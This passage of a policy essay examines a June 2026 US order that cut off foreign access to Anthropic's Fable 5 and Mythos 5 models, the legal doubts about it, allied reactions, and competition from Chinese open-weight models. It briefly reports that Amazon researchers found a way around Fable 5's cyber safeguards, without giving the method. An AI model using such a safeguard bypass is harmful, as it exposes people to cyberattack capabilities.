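A leading country also needs other governments to tolerate its lead, because they can enforce its export controls or ignore them, and welcome its data centers or tax them. If German factories run on American AI, the German government has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than it would if German companies couldn't use it.

This need could last the longest of the three. New factories would make a leader less dependent on foreign goods, but other countries would still have nuclear weapons and, if anything, would have more to fear as the lead grew.

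### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending software.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a license to let any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, use either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was switching both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

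Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic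 had an interest in playing down the problem, but it described its tests in some detail, while Lutnick gave no specifics in his letter.

Neither account suggests that Washington was trying to keep AI's economic benefits to itself. The episode is better evidence of how foreigners react when they lose access than of what a government would do if it deliberately pursued a frontier-first strategy.

On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

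Four days later he ended the license requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

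| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved American organizations |
| July 1 | The general public | Approved American organizations |

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A foreign customer who wanted the newest American model therefore could not simply switch to Anthropic's main competitor.

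### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. He cited a provision of the Export Administration Regulations that covers exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

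Lawyers doubted that either provision went far enough. The military intelligence rule names specific countries, but the order covered nearly all foreigners, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer never received the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

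The department's best argument may be that foreign labs could copy some of the technology through distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, showing a foreigner a program's source code, the version programmers write, counts as a release. Sharing the machine-readable version doesn't, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with an AI model a release.

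In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later.

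The legal doubts about the order are only mildly reassuring to a foreign buyer, because Anthropic had to obey it unless and until a court found it unlawful. The company objected publicly but switched the models off the same day.

### What Britain and the EU lost

The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any ally would be "completely illogical", in a story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Both sources were anonymous, but no country received an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide, as it did for Fable 5.

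Britain's practical loss is easy to exaggerate, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and most users could go back to the model they had been using the week before. The Next Web describes hospitals, banks and researchers who had built Fable 5 into their work. After so short a time, it is more plausible that hospitals were piloting "the most advanced AI model on the planet", as Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, described it.

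Reports that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are also misleading, because ENISA did not yet have access. Anthropic had offered it the original Mythos model, but the EU first had to set up security safeguards. In early June an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The order therefore took away the offer, or at least delayed it. By September 10 ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

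By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get to test it before its release either, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, so this may have been a single decision by one company.

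### Reactions in Europe and Canada

Many European politicians thought the order confirmed their long-held fears. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first time Washington had effectively used its "kill switch" over foreign access to American AI. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States was more than willing to use this power. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis warned of "digital colonization" if Europe didn't develop its own models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called for more European autonomy.

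Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). At the G7 summit a few days later, he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because many important systems could fail at once if they relied on the same model.

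NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after Fable 5 came back. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, citing Politico, describes allies as frustrated by frequent changes in American policy. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure them that the United States would not alienate them over access to AI. But NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* mentions only "adopting powerful AI models", not who may use them. A former NATO official had predicted this omission, because allies tend not to formally discuss subjects they disagree on.

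Criticism also came from outside politics. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to drop the controls because they made it harder to find and fix software flaws.

### What changed afterwards

Much of the public money that politicians mentioned after the cutoff was already planned. PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the EU and Canada presented plans for technological sovereignty in early June, before the order. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund also predated the order.

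On July 30 the European Commission offered companies €10 billion to build seven large AI data centers, according to Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The offer came after the cutoff, but the Commission had announced the idea of such "gigafactories" in February 2025. The €10 billion is less than 2 percent of what the five big American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

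The EU responded to the cutoff partly by seeking more access to American AI. On July 7, the European Commission announced that it would write a blueprint to help European organizations gain access to the most advanced models for cybersecurity (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also planned to be able to evaluate such models itself by 2027 and encouraged organizations to use open-source ones.

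France went further, citing the cutoff when it announced that it would replace the American data analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. This is the clearest change in government procurement linked to the cutoff. But French intelligence officials had wanted a domestic alternative for years, so the cutoff probably sped up the decision more than it caused it. Other European moves away from American search engines, office software and cloud services had begun before June.

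Alex Stamos, security chief of the American company Corridor, said companies were rushing to sign contracts for open-weight models from outside the United States. A company that signs one as a backup may still use Claude, but it can switch faster later and has more bargaining power.

European executives mostly wanted this kind of flexibility. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' industrial software and automation business, said sovereignty should not mean complete self-sufficiency, according to Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers*. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026) shortly after the order, 43 percent of respondents still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when choosing AI. Europe also had few good alternatives. Mistral, the French company that often serves as Europe's AI champion, still trailed the leading American labs.

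### American and Chinese models in use

China's open-weight models were the most obvious substitute. Nobody can withdraw a model a customer has already downloaded, and by mid-2026 the best ones were good enough for much ordinary work. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one important test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Microsoft and other companies were considering offering Chinese models on their platforms.

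Open models were spreading fast. Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, found that their share of the tokens it processed rose from 28 to 62 percent within two months, according to it-daily's *Growing price pressure in the AI market*. But that share included open models from every country, and Vercel's customers are mainly software developers, who can change models more easily than a hospital can. Price probably mattered more than the cutoff. Politis attributes the growing use of Chinese models to businesses' efforts to reduce costs.

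Use of American models can grow even as open models gain share. Use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was still rising in July. On Vercel, closed models' share of tokens fell from 72 to 38 percent, but their use there would still have grown if total tokens rose more than 1.9-fold.

Shares of tokens also overstate how much money open models earn. If open models cost a fifth as much per token as closed ones, a 62 percent share of tokens brings in about 25 percent of the spending. American labs remained strong where customers spend the most. In May 2026 Anthropic alone received 41 percent of corporate spending on AI, according to the same it-daily article.

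China does better on downloads. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the American share of about 16 percent. A download isn't the same as regular use, and most people use American chatbots without downloading them. Still, the figures suggest that the two countries lead in different markets.

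### Selling American AI while restricting it

The American AI Exports Program is supposed to keep other countries from choosing Chinese systems. The Commerce Department spent the autumn of 2025 asking companies how the program should work. In February 2026 officials announced a Tech Corps, which would send Peace Corps volunteers to help partner countries use American AI. These steps may lead to exports, but they are a poor measure of how much American AI other countries have bought through the program.

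The June order made the program harder to sell because the department organizing the exports had just shown that it could withdraw the best product without warning. On June 25, while Fable 5 was still switched off, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported that the State Department was announcing new international AI initiatives in Washington.

A careful buyer might now take the chips from an American package but run a Chinese open-weight model on them, at least as a backup. The Commerce Department can order an American company to stop serving a model to foreigners, but it can't withdraw chips remotely from a data center in Jakarta. Nvidia would still make its sale, while the American labs would lose revenue and influence. This matters because the argument that the United States should become the world's default supplier of AI relies on customers being unable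 to leave easily.

### Kahl's forecast

In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on the "myth" of the AI race, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, predicted a divided outcome. He argued that the two countries are competing in several areas at once, and that a lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. These areas include the best models, computing power, technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons.

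Kahl considers "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" the most plausible result, in which American companies would keep selling the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper systems around the world and put more AI into machines and infrastructure. He thinks Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers made this more likely, because computing power was China's greatest weakness.

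The evidence from 2026 mostly fits his forecast. American labs had the best models and most of the corporate spending, while cheap open models gained users quickly. It is less clear that Chinese AI has taken over foreign factories, because token and download shares are weak evidence of where people use it.

In Kahl's scenario, the leading power would probably have enough revenue to keep developing frontier models, because customers with the hardest problems would still pay for the best AI. It would have more trouble profiting from foreign factories if many of them ran on Chinese systems. Governments that could rely on those systems would also have less reason to follow American export controls.

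His forecast would become much less relevant if AI began improving itself quickly. Kahl argued that the difference between the best American and Chinese models was already marginal for drafting text or writing routine code. The difference would matter much more if the American model could design a much better robot and the Chinese one couldn't. In the German factory example, the American company's income rises from €50 million to almost €200 million as the Chinese alternative becomes useless. A long lead could therefore win back customers who had switched to save money.

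### A short cutoff without retaliation

Supporters of a frontier-first strategy could find the June cutoff encouraging. It lasted 18 days, and foreign users came back. ENISA accepted Mythos 5 when offered it, and the EU began planning for more access. No ally withheld chips, memory or lithography machines, and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica that month. The allies' eagerness to use the best American models suggests that a leader could offer access in exchange for continued supplies.

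But allies had little reason to retaliate. They had lost a three-day-old model, still had Anthropic's older ones, and could see that Americans had lost it too. Officials were already suggesting that the controls might end for everyone. Cutting off chips would have hurt Taiwan or South Korea far more than losing Fable 5 did. Allies might decide differently if they permanently lost access to AI that was doing much of their rivals' work.

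The cutoff also made AI companies' promises of access less valuable. The deals Leicht proposes between middle powers and AI companies rely on the companies to lobby against a cutoff. Anthropic and much of the cybersecurity industry lobbied against this one and may have helped shorten it, but they couldn't prevent it. A company can't guarantee a foreign government access to its next model, because the Commerce Department can block it.
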